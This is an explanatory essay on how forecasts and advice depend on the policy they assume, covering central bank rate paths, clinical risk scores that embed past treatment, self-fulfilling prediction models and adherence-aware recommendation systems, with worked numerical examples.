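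Staff at the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand told Bernanke that markets treat their interest rate paths as forecasts, and sometimes disagree with them. The staff have an interest in defending their practice, but open disagreement is good evidence that traders don't feel bound by the path. Taylor thinks clear communication can deal with the problem, and notes that the Riksbank publishes a range of outcomes around its path. He also points out that people already treat forecasts based on the market's path as guidance. When the Bank of England forecasts inflation of exactly 2%, they assume it endorses that path.

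Another objection is that nine committee members won't agree on a path for the next three years. Taylor answers that Swedish and American policymakers also disagree, and that his own colleagues argue about the market path but use it anyway. Bernanke suggests that each member could submit a projection and the staff could use the median. But some members might not be ready until late in the process, which would leave the staff little time to build the forecast around the median. The median also might not represent the whole committee's view, and at very uncertain times the members might prefer to give no guidance.

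The Fed's method doesn't require agreement, but its inflation projections are harder to interpret. Suppose three participants think inflation would be 2.2%, 2.6% and 3.0% if the interest rate stayed at 4%. They consider rates of 4.4%, 5.2% and 6.0% appropriate, and each projects inflation of 2.0% at their own preferred rate. If the committee then chooses 5.2%, the first participant expects inflation of 1.6% and the third expects 2.4%. Two of the three therefore expect the Fed to miss its target, even though all three published a projection of 2.0%.

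These participants describe what would follow if everything were done properly, as did the possibilists who told Professor Procrastinate to accept the review. Bernanke replies that the median rate should still work as a forecast of what the Fed will do if it is close to the committee's consensus. The dots also show disagreement that can't be seen in the inflation figures. But he acknowledges that the public sometimes mistakes the individual projections for the committee's official view.

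### The Bernanke review

In July 2023, after the Bank of England had badly underestimated the rise in inflation, its governing body asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that other central banks had made similar errors, but he criticized the Bank's software, its models and its heavy reliance on a single central forecast.

Some of his best examples come from the Bank staff's normal practice of assuming only the taxes and spending that ministers have already announced. In February 2021, the staff projected high unemployment because they had to assume that the government would end its scheme for paying furloughed workers' wages, although most people expected an extension. In August 2022, they assumed that ministers would do nothing more about soaring energy bills, although almost nobody believed this, and so forecast high inflation and a long recession.

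In November 2022, the Bank of England put most emphasis on a forecast that assumed a path for interest rates its own committee doubted. Markets expected steep rate increases after a period of financial turmoil, and on that path the Bank forecast a long recession. The Governor told reporters that the recession would be much shallower if the rate stayed constant, and that the committee thought the right rate was closer to the constant one.

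Bernanke recommended that the Bank keep the market-path forecast but give it less prominence, and warn people clearly whenever the committee disagreed with the assumptions. He advised against quietly adjusting other parts of the forecast to compensate, because traders would draw the wrong conclusions about interest rates.

Bernanke's main remedy was to use more *scenarios*, which are forecasts under different assumptions. He drew on the Swedish economist Lars Svensson, who argues that a committee should compare forecasts for several possible policies and pick the policy with the best results. The invented committee could compare forecasts of 2.6% inflation at a 4% interest rate, 2.1% at 5% and 1.6% at 6%. Even an accurate forecast can't support such a choice on its own. Bernanke suggested starting with at least one alternative path for interest rates and one or two scenarios for major risks,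 and publishing those that best explained the decision. The constant-rate forecast could be one of them, but only when a constant rate was plausible.

He left open whether the Bank should publish its own interest rate path. He saw that doing so could make the Bank more open and its guidance stronger, but thought the change too consequential to recommend without further discussion. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from economists who follow the Bank, and report extensive discussion of this omission and of whether the Bank should adopt a dot plot.

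### What the Bank had changed by 2026

*Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) describes the new system. The Bank still publishes a central projection, which a majority of the committee must consider a reasonable baseline, but it adds scenarios where they are useful. The staff also simulate how the economy would develop under different rules for setting interest rates. Since November 2025, committee members have been able to explain their individual views in the minutes. The Bank didn't follow all of Bernanke's advice. He wanted it to abolish its *fan charts*, which show the range of likely outcomes, but it kept them and now bases them only on past forecast errors.

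In April 2026, with war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Two months later, Taylor argued that scenarios can't replace a baseline, because the staff need a baseline to build the scenarios. He also showed what the usual forecast would have looked like. By July, the Bank had resumed publishing a central forecast.

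The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still assumes the interest rate path implied by markets. The committee had just raised its rate to 4%, and the market path reached about 4.9% by the end of 2027. On that path, inflation is 2.0% at the end of 2028 in the central projection, 3.0% in a scenario with persistently higher energy prices, and 1.2% in one with weaker demand.

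The staff used the same market path for the interest rate in all three scenarios. Taken literally, the weak-demand scenario has the committee holding its rate near 4.9% while inflation falls well below target. The Bank acknowledges that the appropriate policy would probably differ if a scenario came true, so the staff reran each one under two rules that let the interest rate respond.

One rule picks the interest rate path that best balances keeping inflation near 2%, keeping output near its sustainable level and avoiding large changes in the rate. Compared with the central projection, its rate is on average 0.7 percentage points higher in the energy scenario and 0.5 points lower in the weak-demand scenario. The other rule responds to spare capacity and to inflation excluding energy, and its rates differ less between scenarios. It doesn't bring inflation back to 2% within the forecast period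 in either the central projection or the energy scenario. The staff have therefore included a policy response without assuming that it succeeds, so the inflation figures can still show a problem.

The Bank cautions that neither rule predicts what the committee will do. Taylor would like the Bank to replace the market path with a steadier one based on a model, as the Riksbank does, but it had not done so by November 2026.

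## Medical risk scores and the treatment they assume

A patient's predicted risk depends on the treatment that the predictor assumes, just as a central bank's inflation forecast depends on the interest rate that its staff assume. Doctors often use a *risk score* to help decide whom to treat. This is a formula that turns facts such as age and blood pressure into the probability of a bad outcome. But developers usually fit these formulas to the records of past patients, many of whom had already received the treatment in question.

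*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's systems produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. These patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well.

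The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on real patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they worried that they couldn't see what else the networks had learned, for instance that pregnancy seemed to lower the risk for the same reason. They used logistic regression instead, a simpler method in which they could find the asthma term and change its weight by hand.

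Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers propose deleting such terms or redrawing them using medical knowledge. This removes an obvious error but doesn't supply the correct risk. Once the asthma term is gone, a patient with asthma gets the same prediction as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, and that prediction still reflects whatever care hospitals gave in the past.

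### From 6.25% to 30%

Suppose that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma die without intensive care and 5% die with it, and that 95% of past patients received it. The records then show a death rate of

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%.

If a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, these patients will be among them, and their deaths will rise from about 63 to 300 in every 1,000. The 6.25% was a good forecast of what would happen if doctors kept treating these patients as before, but the hospital is using it to decide whether to change their treatment.

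If the hospital refits the score to the new records, the predicted risk for asthma patients becomes 30%. The hospital then returns them to intensive care, where 5% of them die. The next refit lowers the predicted risk to 5% and the hospital sends them home again, so no single figure stays correct, as in the example of the jumpy mayor.

### Four kinds of risk

A developer could aim to estimate any of four different risks for these patients:

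| Risk | In the example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Under past care | 6.25% | Doctors who will treat new patients as they treated past ones |
| With no treatment | 30% | Records of untreated patients, and of the reasons why doctors left them untreated |
| Under each treatment | 30% without intensive care, 5% with it | The same for every treatment under consideration |
| Under care guided by the score | 30% if doctors send home everyone below 10% | The risk under each treatment and the rule by which doctors use the score, or a trial |

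Estimating the risk under past care requires the fixed-policy assumption about doctors. *From algorithms to action* says that an ordinary model assumes "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did".

Doctors who use a score to decide whom to treat usually need to know the patient's risk without treatment. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that doctors implicitly assume the score provides this. Often it doesn't, because some people in the records used to build it started treatment after the date of the prediction. For example, British family doctors use QRISK3, a score that predicts heart attacks and strokes over ten years, to decide whom to offer statins. Its developers excluded people who were already taking statins but did not account for people who started later.

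Suppose a similar score puts a patient's risk at 9.2%, 40% of people like her in the records took a statin throughout, and the drug cuts the risk by a quarter. Her risk without the drug is then 9.2% / (1 − 0.4 × 0.25), or about 10.2%. A clinic that offers statins at 10% or above would wrongly turn her away if it used the uncorrected score. Sperrin and colleagues favour corrections of this kind, which take the size of the drug's effect from clinical trials.

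Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show how far apart the answers can be. They used records of 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% risk of dying within ten years if transplants continued at the recent rate. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%, and the chance of being alive after ten years without one was only 5%. If nobody received transplants, between 59% and 62% of such patients would die. (These patients would still be on dialysis, so "no treatment" here means only "no transplant".)

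All of these are reasonable answers to "What are my chances?", but each requires different data. The original study stopped following patients once they had a transplant, so van Geloven and colleagues needed a national registry to find out who died afterwards and calculate the 43%. They didn't need the registry for the 34% or the 5%. All three figures become wrong if hospitals start giving transplants to more people, or to different people. The estimate of 59% to 62% doesn't depend on future transplant policy, but it does depend on causal assumptions about the past.

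Developers often fail to say which risk they estimated. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a review that found 16 models predicting when dialysis patients would die. Five of the models estimated the risk of dying without a transplant, but none of their developers explained what this meant for interpreting the result. Three included deaths after a transplant, and three excluded everyone who later received one. The developers of the other five didn't say how they handled transplants.

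Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, try to define the risk under care guided by the score. They distinguish care without the score from four kinds of care with it, which differ in whether doctors may depart from its recommendations and whether patients get the treatment their doctors choose. The probability the score gives a patient needn't equal her risk under any of these five kinds of care, because a score that changes her treatment also changes her risk.

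### Estimating risk without treatment

Data on patients who didn't get intensive care are an unreliable guide to the risk without it, because doctors rarely withhold it at random. The calculation of 6.25% assumed that those patients were typical.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 asthma patients have mild pneumonia and 900 have severe pneumonia. Without intensive care, 12% of the mild cases and 32% of the severe ones would die, or 30% overall. Doctors keep 50 patients out of intensive care, 40 of them mild cases and 10 severe. About 8 of the 50 die, so the recorded death rate without intensive care is 16%, roughly half the true 30% for the whole group.

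If the records include severity, a developer can correct this by *inverse probability weighting*, which gives the untreated patients at each severity enough weight to represent all patients of that severity. Each of the 40 untreated mild cases stands for 2.5 patients, and each of the 10 untreated severe cases stands for 90. The weighted death rate is 30%, which is correct. But this estimate depends heavily on the ten severe cases, and one more death among them would raise it by nine percentage points.

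The correction requires three assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that the developer has recorded and adjusted for everything that affected both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival. If nobody recorded severity, the developer cannot correct the 16% figure. *Positivity* means that some patients of every kind went untreated. If every severe case had gone to intensive care, the developer could not use weighting to estimate how severe cases fare without it. *Consistency* means that patients in the records fared as they would have if someone had assigned them the treatment they received. Van Geloven and colleagues note that this assumption fails if people take fewer risks when they know a treatment is unavailable.

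Exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to defend, and the data can't confirm it. In the kidney study, four methods gave estimates between 59% and 62%, but all four could be wrong in the same direction. If surgeons favoured healthier patients for reasons the researchers hadn't recorded, the patients left on dialysis were sicker than their records showed, and the true risk without transplants is lower than the estimates.

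A score can even make a useful drug look harmful. In *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a score based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. Her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 15% if she was taking blood pressure medication and 11% if she wasn't. This is no reason for her to stop taking it, because people on the medication are more likely to have had high blood pressure in the past, which the score leaves out. The two figures compare people who take the medication with people who don't, whereas she needs to know how taking it would change her own risk.

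Leaving out the patients who received the other treatment doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients whom doctors had put on the machine, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to use it on new patients.

Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends them as the ideal source of data for these scores. But the 2024 preprint of *The Risks of Risk Assessment* points out that trials are often too small to predict individual risks and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Most developers will therefore have to use ordinary medical records.

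*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) shows that they can do so on a large scale. Its models, applied to the records of 4 million people in Britain, estimate a patient's risk under any of several preventive measures and keep the estimates consistent from one visit to the next. The developer has to know which risk factors cause which. The method also assumes that two measures with the same effect on the risk factors have the same effect on disease. If a pill and an exercise programme lowered blood pressure equally and changed no other risk factor in the model, the model would predict the same benefit from both, even if exercise also protected the heart in some other way.

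### Accurate predictions that harm patients

After introducing a risk score, hospitals commonly check whether its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a score can pass this check even when patients die because of it.

In one example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a score that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited most.

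Some invented numbers show what happens to the accuracy. Take 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| Survive six months with radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survive six months without it | 55% | 20% |

When everyone gets radiotherapy, 100 of the 200 patients survive. The score correctly predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones, and the centre decides to treat only patients above 50%. The number of survivors with slow-growing tumours stays at 60, but the number with fast-growing tumours falls from 40 to 20, so using the score this way leads to 20 more deaths.

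The usual measure of accuracy is the *AUC*, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 after the centre started using the score, because the patients with the worse predictions now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

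If the centre had given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, 95 patients would have survived instead of 80, but the score's AUC would have fallen to 0.58. Anyone comparing the two policies by the score's accuracy would have chosen the one under which more patients died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which doctors treated everyone or no one before the score was introduced. Doctors then use the score to divide patients into two groups and treat only one of them. The mix of patients stays the same. They call a score *self-fulfilling* if its AUC doesn't fall once doctors act on it, and *harmful* if some group's outcomes get worse. When doctors reserve treatment for patients with good prospects, the score is certain to be self-fulfilling if treatment helps both groups and neither group is sure to live or die. The score is harmful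 if it leads doctors to stop treating a group that benefits from treatment, or to start treating a group that treatment hurts.

Neither condition depends on how accurate the score was on past patients, so excellent results before its introduction offer no protection against harm. In practice, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Less treatment may be right for many of them, but the score's accuracy can't show that it is. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, scores could be harmful without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

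A useful score can also appear inaccurate once people act on it. Fybish and Susnjak contrast models that predict death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care, with models that predict readmission to hospital, which prompt help that keeps patients out. Suppose a score separates patients into two equally large groups, and 30% of one and 10% of the other would return to hospital within a month. If visits from a nurse cut the 30% to 10%, the score's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.50, no better than guessing, because both groups now return at the same rate. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might then abandon the score and stop the visits.

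Only 20% of the cancer centre's patients with a prediction of 40% now survive, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But hospitals check calibration much less often than the AUC, and a failed check doesn't prove harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a score was calibrated before doctors used it and is still calibrated afterwards, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. Any score that helps patients by changing their treatment must therefore lose its calibration.

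The usual response to lost calibration is to refit the score, but here that would make matters worse. The refitted score would predict 60% and 20%, the centre would go on treating the same patients, and every later check would show that the predictions were correct. The score would then be performatively stable. Like the election forecaster, the centre would see no reason in its record to change, because the predictions would already include the 20 extra deaths.

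The asthma mistake would have been easier to catch, because 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 6.25% would have died, but the hospital would have learned this only by counting the deaths.

To find out whether a score helps, a hospital has to compare outcomes instead of predictions. It can start by comparing death rates before and after it introduced the score, although other things may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a *cluster randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the score, then compare how their patients fare with those of the others.

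If a score strictly determines who gets treatment, researchers can also compare patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should be alike in most other ways. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to scores that developers update after each patient. The extension works only if researchers can reconstruct the predictions that patients would have received if they had arrived in a different order. Researchers also learn little from a comparison at the threshold about patients far from it, such as those whose predicted risk is close to zero.

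### When an ordinary risk score is enough

Risk scores also have uses other than deciding treatment. If the invented hospital expects 400 pneumonia patients with asthma next year and will keep sending 95% of them to intensive care, it should plan for 25 deaths (6.25%), not the 120 it would expect at a 30% death rate. The preprint of *The Risks of Risk Assessment* accepts ordinary scores for planning care and for giving patients psychological support. *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy* (2019) also regards a prognosis as useful in itself, because it helps patients cope with a diagnosis, but requires evidence of better outcomes before doctors use a score to decide treatment.

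Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend ordinary scores more broadly. They were replying to an article which concluded that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or even harmful, which they call "overstated and misleading". They argue that such a model is meant to estimate how likely an outcome is for someone with certain characteristics, whether or not those characteristics cause it. They are right that a predictor needn't be a cause. An old scar could help predict a patient's risk even though removing it would achieve nothing. But the asthma example would go wrong even if nobody thought asthma protected against pneumonia, because the hospital's error was to take the risk for patients given intensive care and apply it to patients at home.

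The distinction between the four risks also matters less where treatment hardly varies. If only 2% of past patients took a drug that halves a risk of 10%, the risk in the records is 9.9%, and a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug can safely treat that as the risk without it. If every past patient received intensive care, the records show the risk with intensive care and the developer needn't correct for doctors' choices, but the records contain nothing about what would happen at home. Van Geloven and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers can leave many routine treatments unspecified as long as doctors keep using them in the same way. A developer therefore mainly needs to be explicit about the treatment that the score will help doctors choose.

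### What reporting standards ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), the main reporting standard for these models, tells developers to state which clinical decision a model should support. Where relevant, they should also report the treatments that patients received before the prediction, or between the prediction and the outcome, and how they handled the earlier treatments. A careful reader could often work out from this which risk the model estimates, but neither item requires developers to state this risk.

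*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the companion tool that reviewers use to judge the quality of prediction models. Its 34 questions cover matters such as sample size, missing data and the timing of measurements. None of them mentions treatment, so the invented pneumonia score could get good marks on every one.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues found a similar gap in documents that the US and European medicines regulators published between 2021 and 2023. The regulators wanted developers to keep monitoring models after release, but mainly to check how accurate the predictions were. In the radiotherapy example, the predictions became more accurate as more patients died.

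In 2025, van Geloven and colleagues called for extending the guidelines to require developers to state the treatment conditions under which their predictions hold. For the invented pneumonia score, it would be enough to write "6.25% risk of death, provided that 95% of such patients go to intensive care."

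## Recommendations that are followed only part of the time

Doctors who are given a risk score still choose the treatment themselves. Many systems go further and recommend an action. Their designers usually choose the one that would work best if people carried it out, but people often don't. The World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, work out what an adviser should recommend to such people. They make the mixed assumption. At each decision, the listener follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would usually do:

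policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy.

The adviser takes as given how often the listener follows its recommendations (θ) and the usual policy the listener follows the rest of the time. It then looks for the recommendation that works out best for the listener under this mixture.

### A mountain road and a valley road

Suppose an adviser can send a driver along a valley or over a mountain. The valley road is worth 6. The mountain road requires her to follow two instructions, first to turn onto it and then to go left at a junction near the top. If she follows both, the trip is worth 10. If she follows only the first, she gets stuck overnight, which is worth −20. Without advice, she would take the valley road, and she would go right if she reached the mountain junction.

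Once she is on the mountain road, the trip is worth 10θ − 20(1 − θ), or 30θ − 20, where θ is the probability that she follows the second instruction. This is more than the valley route's value of 6 only if θ is above 26/30, or about 0.867. An adviser who expects her to follow the second instruction 80% of the time should therefore send her along the valley, although the mountain road is better for anyone who follows both instructions. Professor Procrastinate's adviser did a similar calculation, with a threshold of 50%.

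Her adherence affects this choice only at the second step. If she ignores the first instruction, she takes the valley road and gets 6, just as if the adviser had recommended it.

If she is equally likely to follow each instruction, recommending the mountain road is worth θ(30θ − 20) + 6(1 − θ):

| Adherence level | Adviser recommends mountain | Adviser recommends valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
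| 0.43 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

A driver who follows only some of the advice can do worse than one who ignores it, even if always following it would help. With the mountain recommendation, a driver who follows 43% of instructions does far worse than one who follows none. The first instruction takes her to a junction she would never have reached on her own, where her usual choice is terrible.

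Assuming full adherence can do unlimited damage. If getting stuck is worth −1,000 instead of −20, a driver who follows 90% of instructions averages about −81 when the adviser recommends the mountain. An adviser who assumes full adherence would still recommend it, because their calculation leaves out the −1,000. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a problem in which advice designed for full adherence leaves the listener worse off than no advice would, by at least that amount. Their proof concerns the worst possible problems, so it doesn't show how much an adviser would lose in an ordinary one.

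### Finding the best advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of repeated choice. At each step the decision-maker is in some state and picks an action, which determines the reward and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Efficient methods for finding the best policy in such a model have existed for decades.

To use these methods, the adviser treats its recommendations as the actions. If the listener follows a recommendation with probability θ, its expected reward is θ times the reward from the recommended action plus (1 − θ) times the reward from the listener's usual action. The adviser weights the next-state probabilities in the same way. This gives an ordinary decision problem that accounts for the listener's unreliability.

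On the driver's route, the adviser can solve this problem by working backwards. Suppose θ is 0.8. At the mountain junction, recommending left is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. At the start, recommending the mountain is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, while recommending the valley is worth 6. The adviser never needs to randomise or keep track of the past, because some fixed rule is always among the best.

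The best result the adviser can achieve never gets worse as adherence rises. Suppose it has the best rule for someone who follows 60% of recommendations, and then advises someone who follows 90%. It could give the old recommendation two thirds of the time and otherwise recommend whatever the new listener usually does. Two thirds of 90% is 60%, so the new listener would behave as the old one did, and the best rule for the new listener must be at least this good. By the same argument, the best advice that takes adherence into account is never worse than no advice. But the adviser has to adjust its recommendation as adherence changes. The table shows what happens if it always recommends the mountain.

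An adviser often doesn't need to know θ precisely, because the best recommendation changes only at certain thresholds. The driver's route has just one, at 0.867. If the adviser knows only that θ lies between 0.8 and 0.95, it gets the best guaranteed result by planning for 0.8, even if the driver's adherence varies within that range in the most damaging way. But planning for 0.8 means choosing the valley, and if θ is really 0.95, the driver gives up about 2.4 points.

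When each choice has an immediate result and doesn't affect the next problem, the best recommendation doesn't depend on adherence. The mayor in the hurricane example made a single decision, so the adviser should have recommended evacuation at any adherence level, and adherence mattered only to the forecast of casualties.

In simulations, the loss from ignoring adherence depended heavily on the listener's habits. In a simulation of a machine that wears out, advice designed for full adherence earned up to 13.3% less than the best advice if the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. The loss was at most about 4% if the operator would at least start a repair once the machine broke. In a simplified medical example, the loss reached 6.5% when doctors habitually prescribed a low dose but was close to zero when they habitually prescribed a high one.

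### Overrides at a retailer and in warehouses

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a retailer of car replacement parts. Merchants there overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides lowered profitability for products in decline but raised it for products in their growth stage. The merchants probably had more information than the tool about newer products, which had little sales history.

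Sun and colleagues studied workers in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. The algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. At other times they chose a larger one, perhaps to save effort. The researchers identified orders for which a worker was more likely than not to overrule the algorithm, and changed the recommended box for those. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The drop in packing time is better evidence of success, because an adviser can always reduce overrides by recommending what people were going to do anyway.

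In both cases, people sometimes overrode the system because they knew something it didn't. The mixed model treats overrides as random, but even random overrides can help when the recommendation is flawed. Suppose the driver's usual right turn at the mountain junction is worth 20 instead of −20 because it leads to a tunnel missing from the adviser's map. If the adviser recommends the mountain and then a left turn, a driver who follows 70% of instructions averages 10.9, compared with 10 if she followed all of them and 6 if she followed none.

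### Advisers that can stay silent

People may follow some recommendations more readily than others. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models adherence as depending on both the situation and the recommendation, and allows the adviser to say nothing.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model and that of Chen and colleagues make different assumptions about people who reject advice. Suppose a driver takes the mountain road 25% of the time without advice and follows a recommendation to take it 10% of the time. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a driver who isn't following the advice may still take the mountain road out of habit, so the chance that she takes it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%. In the model of Chen and colleagues, someone who rejects a recommendation always does something else, so the chance is only 10%, and recommending the mountain road makes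 her less likely to take it than giving no advice would.

To avoid constant interruptions, Chen and colleagues give the adviser a fixed penalty each time it speaks. It then speaks only when the expected benefit of speaking now and advising well afterwards is at least as large as the penalty. They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Flappy Bird, with simulated players who followed most advice 90% of the time but followed advice to make the riskiest move only 70% of the time. A player who greedily collected stars received advice mainly in the stretches with walls, while a cautious player who was good at avoiding walls received it mainly in the stretches with many stars.

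The adviser doesn't have to know the adherence levels in advance. One of the algorithms starts by assuming full adherence, rather than the lowest plausible level, and lowers its estimates as it observes what players do. Assuming full adherence at first makes sense when an adviser can safely learn from mistakes, as in a game, but it would be a bad way to start on the mountain road.

Withholding advice can also save an expert's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the expert's first judgement, and that experts take time to resolve such disagreements. In their framework, the chance that an expert accepts contradicting advice depends on how confident the expert and the AI each are.

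For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AI is right in 80% of such cases, and a correct diagnosis scores 10 points more than a wrong one. Switching to the AI's answer then gains 6 points on average. Suppose also that considering the AI's answer causes a delay that loses 2 points. If the doctor switches half the time, the advice gains 3 points on average, which justifies the delay. If the doctor switches only 30% of the time, it gains 1.8 points, and the AI should stay silent.

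### Quantal response

In the models so far, a listener can be as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. *Quantal response* is the assumption that people choose better options more often, but not always. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, use a common version of it. If u(a) is the value of option a to the listener, then

chance of choosing a = exp(β × u(a)) / sum of exp(β × u(b)) over all options b.

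The number β measures how reliably the listener picks the better option. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the listener comes closer to always choosing the best one, which is the best-response assumption. De Peuter and Kaski also allow for habit by giving some options more weight from the start.

In their model, the listener first thinks of an option and then decides whether to switch to the recommended one. The chance of switching is

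1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain)),

where the gain is how much better the listener thinks the recommended option is. With β = 0.5, people switch 88% of the time for a gain of 4 points, 62% of the time for a gain of 1 point, and 12% of the time if they think the recommendation is 4 points worse.

This can reverse the advice about the mountain road. Turning left at the junction is worth 30 points more than turning right. If the driver knows that and β is 0.5, she will almost certainly turn left, and the adviser can safely recommend the mountain. But if she wrongly believes that turning right is a shortcut worth 12, she will turn left only 27% of the time, and the adviser should choose the valley. The adviser therefore has to predict what she will believe about the two turns. Telling her about the danger may help more than changing the route.

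De Peuter and Kaski designed an assistant that infers people's goals and biases from their reactions to its suggestions. In simulated tasks, such as planning a day trip, it did better than an assistant that ignored those biases. It also did better than systems that first learned the person's goals and then made the decisions themselves.

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses an even more general model, with a separate probability distribution over the listener's actions for every combination of recommendation and situation. This full response policy includes all the models above as special cases, but it is much harder to estimate. With 10 possible actions and 100 situations, the adviser would have to learn 9,000 separate probabilities instead of a single θ.

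### An experiment on when to give advice

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online workers. Each worker read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to violate the terms of release before trial. The researchers knew the real outcomes. In four of the five groups, workers saw an algorithm's estimate after some or all of their first estimates and could then revise their answers.

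For one group, a program decided when to show the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen had trained it on 6,250 earlier predictions by other people, to recognise cases in which the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person. The accuracy score below is one minus the average Brier penalty, so higher is better:

| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Accuracy score | Adopted it exactly when shown |
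|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The program showed workers the estimate in 37% of cases, and they did better than workers who always saw it. The last row is an upper limit, because no real adviser knows the outcome in advance. People with selective advice did slightly worse on this measure than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80, but slightly better on a second measure that penalises large errors less heavily.

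People adopted advice more than twice as often when they saw it only some of the time. Noti and Chen call this a "scarcity effect". In the group that saw advice at random times, people who happened to see it less often were also more likely to adopt it, though the correlation was modest. The experiment can't establish why, but it suggests that an adviser that measures adherence while giving advice constantly shouldn't expect the same rate once it gives advice only occasionally.

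Constant advice also changed how people judged cases on their own. Workers without advice gave 10.5% of defendants a risk of zero, and those estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did. People who received selective advice still predicted zero 11% of the time.

Selective advice led to a better average score than constant advice, but it made one kind of error more common. The share of harmless defendants whom workers rated as high-risk fell from 38% to 23%, while the share of actual violators whom they rated as low-risk rose from 42% to 51%. A court might not consider that an improvement, and judges may respond to advice differently from online workers.

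Another set of experiments suggests that a single adherence level combines two decisions. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave more than 1,100 online workers tasks such as identifying the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. The advice was identical, but some workers were told it came from an AI and others that it came from people. Workers changed between 34% and 54.5% of their answers, depending on the experiment.

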